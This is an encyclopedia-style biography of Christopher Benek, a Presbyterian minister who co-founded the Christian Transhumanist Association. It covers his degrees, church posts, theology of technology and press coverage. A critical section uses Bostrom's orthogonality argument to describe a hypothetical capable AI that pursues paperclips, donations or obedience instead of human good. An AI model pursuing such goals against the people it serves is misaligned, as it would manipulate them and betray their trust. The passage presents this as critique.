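# Christopher Benek, Presbyterian minister and self-described techno-theologian

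## Education, ordination and early church posts

Christopher Benek is a minister of the Presbyterian Church (USA), the largest Presbyterian denomination in the United States. Benek served as an associate pastor in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, and became a pastor in Miami in 2018. Benek is best known outside the church for telling an interviewer in 2015 that an autonomous AI, meaning a self-aware artificial being that makes its own decisions, could take part in Christian redemption. More press followed, including HuffPost's *This Pastor Thinks Robot Preachers Could Be In Our Future*. ReligionLink's directory of sources for journalists lists Benek under headings that include artificial intelligence and bioethics.

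Benek also helped to found the Christian Transhumanist Association. Transhumanism is the idea that new technologies can enhance human beings, and Christian transhumanists add that using technology to improve human life and abilities can be part of the Christian calling. In *Keynote*, a 2019 talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Benek based this view on the biblical teaching that God made humans in God's image and put them in charge of creation. On this reading, all matter is divine technology, and people are its caretakers and co-creators, who honour God when they rearrange it well and rebel when they rearrange it badly.

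In Benek's account, secular transhumanists treat death as the main problem. He agreed that Christians should fight death and disease, but thought they should put the formation of virtue ahead of a technological cure for death. He also did not share the hope of becoming something other than human, and thought the "trans" in the name should mean moving across the full range of human possibility. In the same talk, he admitted that Christian transhumanists had not made these differences clear, and said that the word frightens many evangelicals. Canary Cry Radio, a podcast concerned with biblical prophecy, interviewed Benek in *CCR 095* (2015). Its hosts remained wary, having long seen the search for immortality through technology as contrary to the resurrection that the Bible promises.

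### How the PC(USA) makes a minister

Elected councils, rather than bishops, govern the PC(USA) at four levels: the session runs a single congregation, the presbytery covers a region, the synod covers several presbyteries, and the General Assembly covers the whole denomination. The presbytery matters most for ministers because it oversees their work and they are members of it, not of the congregation they serve. It must also approve the sale of a congregation's property. A synod can hear complaints against a presbytery.

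Someone who wants to become a minister spends at least two years enrolled with a presbytery, first as an inquirer and then as a candidate. The candidate normally completes a Master of Divinity, the standard graduate degree for ordination, which includes Hebrew and Greek, and passes the denomination's examinations in the Bible, theology, worship and church government. The presbytery then certifies that the candidate is ready for a call, which is an invitation to a particular post. A candidate is ordinarily ordained only after receiving a call. In a congregation, a committee searches for a minister, the members vote, and the presbytery decides whether to approve the choice.

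Congregations call associate pastors in the same way, with a vote of the members and the presbytery's approval. An associate pastor is a fully ordained minister who works under the pastor's direction and often looks after one area, such as young people or mission. The pastor normally chairs the session and has overall responsibility for the church's worship and staff. Church rules ordinarily bar an associate from becoming the next pastor of the same congregation, so an associate who wants to lead a church usually has to move.

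It is unclear when and where Benek was ordained. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's author profile, *Chris Benek*, confirms that he was ordained in the PC(USA) but doesn't give the date or the presbytery. Neither do the biographical notes that Canary Cry Radio published in 2015 or those in The Future Christian Podcast's *Chris Benek talks techno-theology and Christian transhumanism* (2021). Presbyteries keep minutes of the ordinations they carry out, so a record should exist.

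### Degrees from Pittsburgh and Princeton

Pittsburgh Theological Seminary's *Commencement* (2014), the printed programme for the ceremony of 6 June 2014, lists "Christopher James Benek" of Hilton Head Island, South Carolina, among the graduates receiving the degree of Doctor of Ministry. The seminary's web page *Graduation 2014* (2014) has the same entry and counts eleven Doctors of Ministry in a class of 51. Benek's project was about technological futurism, the study of how technology may develop, and its possible role in humanity's share in God's renewal of the world. Most of the other ten wrote on pastoral or doctrinal subjects, such as small groups, praying with scripture, and a congregation whose growth had stalled. Benek's interest in the theology of technology therefore began at least eight months before the press noticed it.

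A Doctor of Ministry is a professional doctorate for practising clergy. Seminaries normally admit people who already hold a Master of Divinity or its equivalent and have worked in ministry, and students keep their church jobs while they study. The article *Six Ministers Awarded Doctorates from Pittsburgh* is about a version of the degree that the seminary ran jointly with the University of Edinburgh. Its aim was theological reflection on the practice of ministry, particularly in the minister's own local setting, and it ended in a final project and a thesis. The degree certifies that a working minister has completed advanced study and a substantial project. It is not a PhD, which trains people for original academic research, and it does not certify technical knowledge of computing or AI. It is also not a step towards ordination, since its holders are usually ordained before they start.

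HuffPost described the degree as a Doctor of Ministry "in theology and science". This fairly describes what Benek studied, but Pittsburgh Theological Seminary treats science and theology as a focus within its Doctor of Ministry, and the 2014 programme does not distinguish Benek's degree from the others. The focus has attracted clergy with quite different backgrounds. One, who wrote the seminary's *Combining Science and Theology in a Doctor of Ministry Program* (2018), had spent 32 years as a psychiatric and forensic nurse.

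Canary Cry Radio went further and called it the world's first Doctor of Ministry programme to concentrate on theology and science. According to Pittsburgh Theological Seminary's *Rachelle McCalla at the Intersection of Faith, Science, and Writing* (2021), McCalla, a pastor and novelist who took the same focus, knew of no other seminary with a degree like it. This is one graduate's impression, published by the school itself, and it makes it plausible that the programme was unusual but doesn't establish that it was the world's first.

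Benek's earlier degrees are less well documented. The notes from Canary Cry Radio list advanced degrees in "Ministry/Theology (Ethics)" from Princeton Theological Seminary, and the description of *Ep 27* of the Christian Transhumanist Podcast (Redding and Benek, 2017) calls him a "graduate of Princeton Theological Seminary". Neither gives a year or an exact degree title. Guests usually supply such notes, so both are probably based on Benek's own account. His admission to the Pittsburgh programme makes it very likely that he held a Master of Divinity or something equivalent, but it doesn't show which school awarded it.

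In February 2015 the transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan reported that Benek had master's degrees in divinity and theology from "Princeton University", in the Gizmodo article that first brought Benek wide attention. Istvan almost certainly meant Princeton Theological Seminary, a separate institution in the same town that people often confuse with the university. The university has no divinity school and does not award a Master of Divinity. The seminary awards both that degree and a Master of Theology, which students usually take afterwards. Those two degrees and the Pittsburgh doctorate make three, which fits with Benek working on a "fourth" advanced degree in June 2015, according to notes from Canary Cry Radio.

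That fourth degree was to be in technology and theology at Durham University in England. The 2017 and 2021 podcast notes do not mention it, and there is no sign that Benek finished it.

### Providence Presbyterian Church and the Hilton Head question

Istvan's Gizmodo article very likely contains a second mistake. It calls Benek an associate pastor of Providence Presbyterian Church "in Florida", but a PC(USA) congregation of that name is on Hilton Head Island, South Carolina, according to the address in the church's job advertisement, *Student Ministries Director* (2026).

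Providence is a common name for Presbyterian churches, so the name alone would prove little, but the graduation list from Pittsburgh Theological Seminary places Benek on Hilton Head Island eight months before Istvan's article. The simplest reading is that Benek worked at the Hilton Head church and that Istvan had the right congregation in the wrong state. This is an inference, because the seminary printed a place rather than a church beside each graduate's name and did not explain whether the graduate lived there, worked there or came from there. However, a Doctor of Ministry student would normally be serving a congregation at the time, so home and workplace are likely to be close together.

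A general web search found no staff list, bulletin or annual report from Providence that names Benek. The church's files, the presbytery's minutes or a back issue of a Hilton Head newspaper could show whether he served there.

Bredeson's local magazine article about the congregation, in *Diversity of Faith*, does not mention Benek. The omission means little, because the article describes a class on *The Chosen*, a television drama whose first season came out in 2019, when Benek was already in Miami. The article names Cibele Santos as Providence's associate pastor for Family Ministries and Missions. Benek held nearly the same title in Fort Lauderdale, but the similarity is not evidence of what he did on Hilton Head.

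Istvan may have placed the church in Florida because Benek was moving there. HuffPost called Benek a "Florida pastor" in an article prompted by an appearance on *The Daily Show*, a satirical television programme, and Canary Cry Radio was already listing that appearance in June 2015. If Benek changed churches around the time of the interview, Istvan could easily have named the old church but the new state. HuffPost may also have taken "Florida" from the earlier article, in which case the two reports are not independent.

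### First Presbyterian Church of Fort Lauderdale

The Fort Lauderdale post is better documented, although most of the evidence comes from one American Christian news site that ran Benek's columns. A photograph caption in Benek's column *The Intersection of Theology and Technological Futurism* gives the full title as associate pastor of Family Ministries and Mission at First Presbyterian Church in Fort Lauderdale. The author line of another column, *What If Everything We Call 'Natural' Is Actually 'Technological'?*, gives the same title but with "Missions" instead of "Mission". The Mormon Transhumanist Association also describes Benek as an associate pastor in Florida, without naming the church.

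First Presbyterian Church of Fort Lauderdale, a prominent congregation, dates its founding to 1912, a year after the city was incorporated, and says many of the city's first civic leaders were involved. It calls itself the second largest church in the Presbytery of Tropical Florida. Its size would explain why Redding and Benek could advertise their 2017 conversation as one with the "pastor of a large Presbyterian church". The phrase is less accurate about Benek's rank, since an associate pastor does not head a church.

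No job description for the post has been found. The title suggests that Benek was responsible for work with children, young people and their parents, and for the church's service and outreach. The 2026 advertisement from Providence Presbyterian Church is for a different job, but the comparable work with young people there includes Sunday school, youth groups, mission trips and help with confirmation classes. It is unknown how First Presbyterian divided such work between Benek and the rest of its staff. The title does not mention technology, and it makes clear that his paid work was ordinary parish ministry.

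The Fort Lauderdale post has to be dated from Benek's columns, which the Christian Post's author page lists newest first. The column on the "natural" and the "technological" appears between one that followed the December 2015 gene-editing summit in Washington and one about Pokémon GO, a mobile game released in July 2016. If the author line is as old as the column, Benek was in the post by some point in 2016. The start could be as early as the first half of 2015, if HuffPost was accurate in calling Benek a "Florida pastor". It is unlikely to be much earlier, because Istvan still placed Benek at Providence in February 2015.

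It is also unclear when Benek left the Fort Lauderdale post. In March 2018 The Christian Post quoted him in a report on reactions to Stephen Hawking's death, and the photo caption still gave his Fort Lauderdale title. Editors often reuse captions with photos, and this one matches the caption on the futurism column almost word for word, so it is weak evidence that he still held the job that spring. He moved to Miami in 2018.

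## From parish work to writing on technology and AI

Benek has usually explained interest in technology as part of a pastor's job. Benek told HuffPost that religious leaders who ignore technological change cut themselves and their congregants off from society, when Christ calls Christians to be involved in it. The link with family ministry is clearest in an early 2018 interview in The Christian Post, *Artificial Intelligence, Transhumanism and the Church*. When the reporter raised smartphone addiction among young people, Benek answered that children who don't know what an idol is will not recognise one in a phone, and that Christian adults have to moderate their own use too.

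### Influences

In February 2017 Redding and Benek recorded a podcast about, among other things, how a Presbyterian pastor became a transhumanist. The episode notes list a theologian, two documentaries and two books, but not what Benek took from each, though his other writing allows a reasonable guess.

The theologian is Ron Cole-Turner. The Christian Transhumanist Podcast introduced him as a Professor of Theology and Ethics at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary who had written books on genetic modification and on transhumanism. Cole-Turner very probably taught Benek during Benek's doctorate there.

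The notes list *Bigger Stronger Faster*, Chris Bell's film about steroids in American sport, alongside the question of whether steroids are bad and the golfer Tiger Woods's laser eye surgery. The point is presumably to ask why an athlete may sharpen his eyesight with a laser but may not build muscle with a drug. In *The Singularity*, a column for The Christian Post, Benek used similar examples, including pacemakers, hip replacements and eye surgery that gives better than normal vision, to argue that people have long used technology to maintain and improve their bodies.

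*Transcendent Man* is a portrait of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the Singularity, a predicted time when AI overtakes human intelligence and goes on improving itself. The books are *Simply Christian* and *Surprised by Hope* by N. T. Wright, an English New Testament scholar. Wright argues that Christians should hope for a renewed earth and a bodily resurrection, rather than expect to leave the earth for heaven, as many believers do. The "surprising connection" between Kurzweil and Wright advertised in the episode's description is probably that both expect this world to change radically and neither expects people to escape from it.

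Wright's influence is the easiest to find in Benek's writing, which repeatedly refers to "new creation" and to taking part in Christ's redemptive purposes. Kurzweil's influence is clearest in the Singularity column, where Benek suggested that technology might one day produce immortal bodies and so help God bring about a world without death. By 2019, Benek thought Christian transhumanists should give death a lower priority.

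### The columns

Most of Benek's columns for The Christian Post can be dated only approximately. *Why Christians Should Embrace Transhumanism* had appeared by mid-June 2015, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, reposted it. Benek conceded that Christians had been right to distrust people who wanted to become "post-human", a wish he associated with self-glorification and private gain. But he argued that transhumanism's practical aims included things Christians had always wanted, such as curing disease and restoring sight and hearing, so he urged Christians to join the movement and use their numbers to guide it.

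The argument depends on redefining "transhumanism." A Christian can support cancer research without calling it transhumanism, and a shared interest in medicine will not persuade someone who thinks the movement is about escaping human limits. Russell Moore, then head of the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm, was one such critic. In *'Christian transhumanist' engages scientists about the future*, Ashcraft quotes Moore comparing Christian transhumanists to a society of carnivorous vegans because, in his view, scripture already tells people how to transcend death, and the way is not technological.

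In the column on the "natural" and the "technological", probably from 2016, Benek argued that "artificial" is the wrong word for artificial intelligence. He reasoned that Christians believe God made human beings, so humans are an artificial intelligence in relation to God, yet they are also natural. He proposed "alternative intelligence" instead and said the change should start a discussion of how to treat such intelligences ethically. He also suggested that everything natural is technological, an idea he developed in the 2019 keynote. This idea gives Christians a reason to look after machines as well as forests, but it does not help them decide which machines to build, because calling everything technological does not distinguish good technology from bad.

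Benek's *Stephen Hawking Is Wrong About the End of the World* dates from about mid-2017. The physicist had said that humanity must settle other planets within a century to avoid extinction. Benek called this absurd and predicted that the earth would be remade as a new creation. He compared Hawking's wish to leave with the kind of Christianity that neglects the earth because believers expect to escape to heaven. He did not object to space travel undertaken out of care for the universe rather than fear.

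This theology is consistent with Wright's, but it doesn't answer Hawking's point. Hawking had named particular dangers, including nuclear war and engineered viruses, and Benek did not try to show that they were unlikely. His confidence came from a belief about God's plans and from faith in human inventiveness. Someone who shares both could still think a catastrophe is possible before those plans are fulfilled.

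### The Christian Transhumanist Association

Micah Redding had the idea for the Christian Transhumanist Association, and Benek helped to turn it into an organisation. According to the association's own history, Redding posted a sign-up form in June 2013 and published a call for interest the following month. Another 24 people, not including Benek, signed a statement of interest. Benek joined the discussion on 29 March 2014. Two weeks later he, Redding and a third member, Dorothy Deasy, met by video to start the practical work. Tennessee recognised the association on 15 May, with Redding as executive director and Benek as chair of the board.

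NEOHUMAN (2017), a podcast that interviewed Benek, fairly called him "co-founder". *Deus ex machina*, an article for The Guardian (Solon, 2017), used the more exact title "founding chair". In the 2019 keynote, Benek claimed to be "the initiator of the formalized institution". That goes further than the association's history, which credits the whole group with the decision to organise.

The association was small. About fourteen people joined during its first membership campaign in February 2015, and its first major donation was $1,200 for a project that supplied infant warmers. In 2016 it published a statement of belief. Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* highlights the statement's hope that technology, together with following Christ, will help people "become more human". This is close to Benek's reading of "trans" in the 2015 column. Benek and Deasy left the board in early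 2017, saying they wanted to let others serve and to focus on other activities. Benek had been chair for just under three years.

### The redemption argument

Istvan's Gizmodo article of February 2015 contained only a few sentences of Benek's best-known argument. Benek set it out more fully that June in *All Christians Believe in Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Christ's redemption is for all of creation. God will renew the world instead of discarding it, and Benek includes even the family pets that have died.
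2. An autonomous AI would belong to creation. People would build it by rearranging matter that God made, with a creative ability that God gave them.
3. God invites created beings to help with redemption, by making the world better little by little.
4. An AI that could reason, love and feel compassion would be able to help as well, so Christians should encourage it to do so.

Benek's argument depends heavily on his definition of AI. In the essay, he described a self-aware being with emotions, in effect a more intelligent version of humanity, but he did not try to show that anyone could build one. The first two steps of the argument would only place an AI among the things God will renew, along with rivers and rocks. Only self-awareness and feelings would make it a participant in that renewal, because a helper has to understand the task and choose it, whereas a dead pet can be restored without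 doing anything.

The essay's title comes from a supporting argument that if God existed first and made humans, then humans are themselves artificial intelligences. Since God redeems humans, the argument goes, being artificial can't be a reason to exclude anyone.

*The redemption of artificial intelligence*, a reply from the Mormon Transhumanist Association in November 2015, tested this analogy against Mormon beliefs about the soul. In the most widely accepted Mormon account, human spirits are the children of heavenly parents. Children are the same kind of being as their parents, so humans are not artificial and the analogy fails. It also fails if individual persons have always existed, as other Mormons believe, because then nobody made them. It partly holds in a rarer view, in which personal identity emerges as matter becomes organised. The reply still reached Benek's conclusion, arguing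 that if all matter can become sacred, an AI can be redeemed whether or not humans resemble it.

Most other Christians do believe that God created human beings, so they accept the analogy's premise. But God's ability to make persons does not show that people can make them too. Benek answered that creatures made in the likeness of a creator could be expected to make something autonomous themselves. This makes the idea more plausible to a believer but does not prove it.

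In *H+ 2*, a column for the religion website Patheos, the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters objected to the wider hope that technology can redeem anything, writing that redemption is a gift of God's grace. Benek's wording in the 2015 essay is compatible with this view, since people and AIs only help, and the world becomes perfect through the power of Christ. The objection applies more strongly to the Singularity column, with its hope that engineers might deliver immortality.

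### The image of God and the soul

A more common objection is that humans have a status no machine could share. Gizmodo quoted Jason Summers, a scientist who writes on Christianity, as saying that Christians often reject strong AI (AI at least as intelligent as humans) because humans bear the image of God. Others hold that God gives people souls and that a machine, however intelligent, has none. On either view, an AI might be a useful tool for a church but could not be a fellow believer.

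In the HuffPost interview, Benek replied that humans are special to God because God loves them. He said their identity doesn't rest on being the most intelligent creatures, so they need not feel intimidated by something cleverer. This is a good answer to the fear that a superior machine would make people worth less. It also avoids a danger that the bioethicist Fabrice Jotterand described in the Christian Post article that included Benek's 2018 interview: if the law grants personhood based on the ability to perform certain functions, robots may gain rights while disabled people lose status.

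But the reply doesn't establish that a machine could have a soul or bear God's image. It changes the question to whether God would love a machine the way God loves people. Benek's belief that redemption covers all creation suggests that God would, but doesn't prove it. Someone who thinks God's love for humans is bound up with their souls has no new reason to agree. The reply is also in some tension with the redemption argument, in which the AI qualifies as a participant because of what it can think and feel.

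### Would a more intelligent being be a better one?

Benek said that an AI could take part in redemption and might also teach people about following God. In *Artificial Intelligence Will One Day Lead People to New Levels of Holiness*, a 2015 Christian Post column, he predicted that strong AI would conclude that war is unproductive and would choose to take part in Christian discipleship. He suggested that because it would think so much faster than people, it might also grow spiritually much faster and could end up teaching them.

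Benek applied this idea to robot preachers. On *The Daily Show*, he said that a being able to process all the information on Earth "could write a pretty good sermon". He told HuffPost that a robot pastor could have the delivery of Billy Graham or Martin Luther King and the compassion of Mother Teresa, and could meet needs that human pastors often can't. He thought such preachers would naturally work for peace and justice because they would have more information and intelligence than humans and none of their emotional and mental limits.

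The weak word here is "naturally". The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at working out how to achieve one's goals, and that skill doesn't determine what the goals are. A very capable machine built to make paperclips would understand that people value peace, but it would have no reason to value peace except when peace helped it make paperclips.

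Benek conflated a robot preacher's ability with its goals, which Bostrom's argument treats as separate. Reading every sermon ever written could make a machine an excellent writer of sermons, but it would not make the machine care about the congregation. A machine whose goal was donations or obedience could use the same skill to get them. Bostrom's claim is about what is possible, so it doesn't rule out a kind and wise AI, but somebody would have to give the AI good goals, or it would have to acquire them in some way other than becoming more intelligent.

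Benek could answer that the AI in the 2015 essay is compassionate by definition. But then its holiness would come from its compassion, and the prediction that greater intelligence leads to holiness would lose its support. A philosopher might also reply that any sufficiently rational being would discover moral truths and follow them. Christians have their own reason to doubt this, because in traditional teaching the devil is an angel, more intelligent than any human, who knew God and rebelled.

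Peters reached a similar conclusion from theology in *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* (2022), answering no because intelligence has "no built-in moral compass". Christians value love more highly because it directs a person towards God, the neighbour and the common good. More intelligence would count as spiritual progress only if something had already directed it towards these ends.

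Several writers had noticed the practical risk. In *Can Androids Pray for Digital Salvation?*, a newspaper column about Benek's essay, Page pointed out that AIs could also make the world worse, and imagined robots of rival denominations quarrelling over eternal life. Lincoln Cannon, president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, said in The Daily Dot's *Artificial intelligence will make religion obsolete within our lifetime* that a religious superintelligence might be the best kind or the worst, "sublimely compassionate or horribly oppressive".

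In the 2015 holiness column, Benek warned that people could program weak AI, meaning systems without autonomy, with "unholy intentions", and called for global agreements to restrain dangerous machines. The optimism applied to strong AI, and by September 2017 Benek seemed to have qualified that too. Solon reported Benek as saying that AI can take part in Christ's redemptive purposes if people ensure that it is imbued with Christian values. The phrase about values is Solon's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence alone, but it suggests that Benek did not expect AI to have good values automatically.

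The Christian Post interview a few months later also suggests that Benek no longer expected intelligence to take care of morality. In it, Benek compared AI to nuclear physics, which can produce weapons or clean energy, and said that the character of the people who make a technology passes into what they make. Benek also mentioned advising a foreign government to invest a billion of its currency in AI safety, but would not name the government. There is no independent confirmation of that advice, though it would fit the same change of view.

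### The 2019 keynote and the automation crisis

Benek put the later view most plainly in the keynote: "Only virtuous people will create virtuous tech." He blamed churches for complaining about technology while investing nothing in the people who build it, and wanted them to offer scientists and engineers pastoral care and incentives to form good character. This view is far easier to reconcile with Bostrom than Benek's 2015 prediction was, but it is still incomplete because well-meaning engineers can build a system that behaves in ways they did not intend or foresee.

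In the keynote, Benek gave this advice as part of a retelling of the Bible in technological terms. Humans are God's "alternative intelligence", and Benek remarked that even a cat did not seem artificial. Sin is a virus in a system that can't repair itself, and Jesus brings the antivirus and permanently patches the system on the cross. Benek compared co-creation to a father colouring with a four-year-old. If the child one day becomes the better artist, the father loses neither love nor authority. Benek was speaking of God and humanity, but the comparison also fits the earlier advice not to fear an AI that outgrows its makers.

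Benek uses some scientific ideas loosely. He used quantum superposition, in which a particle has no single definite value until someone measures it, to describe how Jesus saw godly possibilities and "observed" them into reality. Physicists cannot choose the result of a measurement, so the comparison works only as a metaphor.

Benek's most urgent subject was jobs. A column from about 2015, listed on his author page, warned churches that intelligent machines would eliminate a large share of human jobs within 20 years. In early 2018 he asked pastors to look out from the pulpit and imagine half the congregation unemployed. The Christian Post's *Will the Church Survive in an Automated World?* has no byline but is probably Benek's, since it uses the same image. It attributes the figure of one half to a 2013 Oxford study of jobs at risk of automation. That study put the clergy among the occupations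 least likely to be automated, which is somewhat at odds with the idea of a robot preacher.

Benek was also drafting an overture, a formal proposal to the denomination's General Assembly, for a council to advise churches on emerging technology. The Christian Post article says the proposal was for the "Presbyterian Church of America", almost certainly meaning the PC(USA), since the Presbyterian Church in America is a separate and more conservative body.

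In the keynote, Benek forecast 11 to 22 percent unemployment in the United States by 2030, taking the figures from "the McKinsey report". The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, had estimated how much work automation might displace and how many people might have to change occupation. Those are not unemployment rates, because many displaced workers find other jobs. Benek partly acknowledged this when he answered questions, saying that there would still be jobs and that the suffering would come in the transition.

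Benek then said that 57 percent of American churches have 100 members or fewer, and that if these churches lost 11 percent of their giving, half of the American church would be gone by 2030. A fall of that size would not by itself close most small churches, though they are vulnerable. Benek proposed that congregations stop depending on offerings and start self-supporting ventures. He told the audience that churches would be better off for having prepared even if the crisis never came.

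## Press attention and the title "techno-theologian"

In a 2014 blog post, Benek replied to Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI, arguing that Hawking had ignored how many people consider themselves spiritual beings and how much good that belief had done. News sites were quoting the post by February 2015, after Zoltan Istvan's Gizmodo article had drawn press attention to Benek's views.

### The headlines of February 2015

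Istvan's article probably came out on Wednesday 4 February 2015, because Raw Story, an American news site, dated it to "Wednesday" and Giulio Prisco was complaining about the coverage by Sunday 8 February. Prisco had founded the Turing Church, an online transhumanist group, and counted Benek as a friend. In *Religion in the Time of Superintelligence*, Prisco (2015) called the headlines in Raw Story and the Daily Mail "sensationalist".

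Benek's quoted remarks in Gizmodo were fairly modest. He wanted Christians to encourage an autonomous AI to take part in redemption. He also said that the Holy Spirit can work through anything, that some churches might one day promote religious AI, and that AI might help people understand God better. He did not mention conversion in any of the quotations. "Robot pastors" was Istvan's phrase, in a sentence about what America might become if Benek was right. Istvan also suggested that people might do better to listen to a superintelligence than to convert it, and reported that Benek agreed.

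Raw Story ran the headline "Evangelists plan to convert atheist computers to Christianity", which presented one associate pastor's remark about machines that did not exist as a plan by a group of evangelists. The article claimed that several pastors and theologians had told Istvan that Jesus could save a computer, but Benek was the only pastor Istvan quoted on the point. Prisco, the other person who thought an AI could be saved, expected superhuman AIs to reject traditional religions.

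The headline's word "convert" has some basis, since a Christian who encourages an autonomous being to join in Christ's work is arguably inviting it to become a Christian. But the headline left out Benek's condition that such a being exist.

The Daily Mail was more careful, asking "Will religions try to convert artificial intelligence?" and then closely paraphrasing Benek. It also printed a longer passage in which Benek predicted that AIs smarter than humans would understand morality better and might end poverty and war. The passage probably came from the 2014 blog post, because International Business Times quoted its last sentence, about AIs leading humans to "new levels of holiness", and cited the post.

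A misprint suggests that the Mail did not interview Benek itself. Gizmodo quoted Benek as saying "we have should encourage" AI to participate. The same error appears in the copy of the Mail story that a blog, the Nunez Report (2015), reposted on 9 February.

Reports soon paraphrased Benek's statement instead of quoting it. International Business Times began its report by saying that AI "should be encouraged to become religious". On 17 February the South African site TimesLIVE (2015), crediting that outlet, wrote that Benek "wants to convert" AI. Nine days later itwbennett wrote on the technology forum Slashdot, in *Machine Intelligence and Religion*, that Benek had "raised eyebrows on the Internet" by saying Christians should seek to convert AIs.

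Prisco reported that Benek chaired the Christian Transhumanist Association, but neither Gizmodo nor Raw Story mentioned it. The omission made the story seem stranger than it was, because readers saw an ordinary Presbyterian pastor with a startling opinion rather than an officer of a transhumanist organisation talking to a prominent transhumanist.

### The Daily Show, HuffPost and Clarence Page

Benek's appearance on *The Daily Show* almost certainly aired on Wednesday 15 April 2015. TheBlaze's *Here's What Happened When a Supposedly Atheist 'Daily Show' Correspondent Sat Down* (2015), published on Friday 17 April, said the segment had aired "Wednesday night". HuffPost gave the date as 15 March, but that was a Sunday and the programme aired on weekdays, so HuffPost probably got the month wrong.

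In the segment, the correspondent Jordan Klepper jokingly proposed that Jesus was due for a "reboot" and considered two candidates for the future of Christianity. He mocked the leather jacket of the first, Carl Lentz, a fashionable New York pastor known for his friendship with the singer Justin Bieber. The second was Benek, who argued that robots might have a part in Christianity's future and hoped for beings that would "lead us to a new path of holiness".

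Klepper and HuffPost both interviewed Benek, who by then was talking readily about robot preachers. HuffPost's headline, that this pastor "thinks robot preachers could be in our future", was therefore fair, though Istvan had introduced the idea into the coverage two months earlier as his own interpretation. Reporters' questions may have drawn Benek towards the subject, but his 2014 prediction about holiness shows that he already expected AIs to be spiritual guides of some kind.

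Benek responded to the conversion story in June, in the essay on Christians and artificial intelligence. He wrote that people, especially Christians, kept asking whether computers could really be converted, and promised to answer after explaining what "AI" meant. He instead concluded that a humanlike AI could "absolutely" help make the world better, without saying whether Christians should try to convert one or what conversion would involve.

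The newspaper columnist Clarence Page used this essay rather than the Gizmodo interview. He quoted its definition of AI at length, including its joke about toasters, which gave readers a better idea of Benek's position than most of the February reports had. The column must be later than the essay and probably dates from mid-2015. Page wrote that Benek had "gained international attention", which was true by then, and papers as distant as West Hawaii Today ran the syndicated column. Page also identified Benek as an associate pastor in Fort Lauderdale, so Benek had probably moved there by that summer.

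### A regular source

After 2015 Benek appeared in the press in two ways. Some writers interviewed Benek again, while others reused the Gizmodo quotation.

The reuse is easy to trace because the same errors appear in each copy. *AI Does Not Pose A Challenge To Christianity*, a blog post, reproduces a passage that describes Benek as an associate pastor at Providence Presbyterian Church "in Florida" and changes "redemption to all of creation" to "redemption of all of creation". Insights, a magazine of the Uniting Church in Australia, has the same description and the same changed word. Both refer to what Benek told Gizmodo "in 2015", so both gave a position that Benek had already left. This repetition made Benek's name familiar, but it adds no new evidence about what Benek thought.

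The blog post's writer objected that people need redemption because they sin, whereas a machine without free will cannot sin and so needs no redemption. This objection applies only partly to Benek's argument, which includes animals and the rest of nature, even though they do not sin either. His argument also concerns an AI that makes its own decisions, and such an AI might be able to sin.

*Hey Siri, did Jesus come to save the robots too?*, published by the Australian outlet Eternity News, included new comments from Benek. He said that if people could create a strong AI indistinguishable from humanity, God's "saving grace would be extended to them/us as well". In the Gizmodo quotation, he had only implied that God would save an AI as well as accept its help.

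In 2017 Christian transhumanism reached a more literary audience through the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2006, after losing her Christian faith. *God in the Machine* (O'Gieblyn, 2017), published in The Guardian on 18 April, was an abridged version of her essay in the magazine n+1. *Transhumanism* (Peterson, 2017) described the longer version as connecting the transhumanist hope of perfecting humanity with Christian teaching about the end of the world. Micah Redding, Benek's co-founder, followed the essay with an interview. Redding's post *N+1 Magazine* (2017) said that the essay led to "a significant encounter with Christian Transhumanism" and that O'Gieblyn had found herself on a winding path back to Christianity. The essay is evidence of interest in the movement rather than in Benek personally.

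Benek himself appeared in The Guardian that September, when Olivia Solon sought a Christian view for her report on the engineer Anthony Levandowski and a new religion devoted to AI. The remark about imbuing AI with Christian values comes from that article. ReligionLink describes Benek in its directory as a "frequent commentator" on technology and theology.

Benek spoke at greater length on podcasts than in news reports. The Sci-Fi Christian's *Episode 388* (2015) was a special interview with him on subjects from virtual reality to cybernetic enhancement, and his conversation on NEOHUMAN in April 2017 lasted almost an hour. Many of these programmes were made for Christians or transhumanists, so they show demand for Benek among people already interested in the subject.

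Benek came to find the press's interests rather narrow. He opened his 2019 keynote to the Mormon Transhumanist Association by remarking that reporters are "enamored with what happens when you put water on a robot", meaning baptism, and that he worried about it less. He added that people usually "hear what they want to hear".

Benek was still speaking on the subject in June 2026. Saint Michael's *Pub Theology 2026 Night Two* (2026) describes his talk "Thinking Machines? AI, Neurotechnology, and the Image of God", part of a church series held in a pub on Monday evenings. The talk was probably on 8 June, since the series opened on 1 June. It was about what it means to be human as AI and neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) develop, and whether these technologies challenge or deepen the belief that people bear God's image.

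### "Techno-theologian, futurist, ethicist"

The notes for the NEOHUMAN interview call Benek a "techno-theologian, futurist, ethicist, Christian Transhumanist", public speaker and writer. Four years later, The Future Christian Podcast used the same six labels in the same order, added "tech pastor", and said that Benek was "widely recognized" as all of them. Both podcasts almost certainly took the list from a biography that Benek supplied, so its repetition does not show wide recognition.

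Most of the labels reasonably describe what Benek does. "Futurist" fits the subject of the doctoral project, and "ethicist" may refer to the study of ethics at Princeton that other notes mention. The Christian Post's *Tech pastor launching Miami's oldest church in virtual reality format* used "tech pastor" when Benek was leading both a congregation and a technology nonprofit. "Techno-theologian" is the hardest to assess because no church or university appoints people to such a position, and anyone who writes theology about technology could use the title.

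The related word "techno-theology" had already appeared in academic writing as a criticism. In *Sketches Towards a Theology of Technology*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, DeLashmutt (2006) used it for a quasi-religion that had grown up around computing. Its followers look to technology for things that Christians seek from God, such as a good life and victory over death. DeLashmutt argued that an authentic theology points beyond itself to something transcendent and infinite, and called techno-theology "inauthentic" because it puts its hope in finite things that people make.

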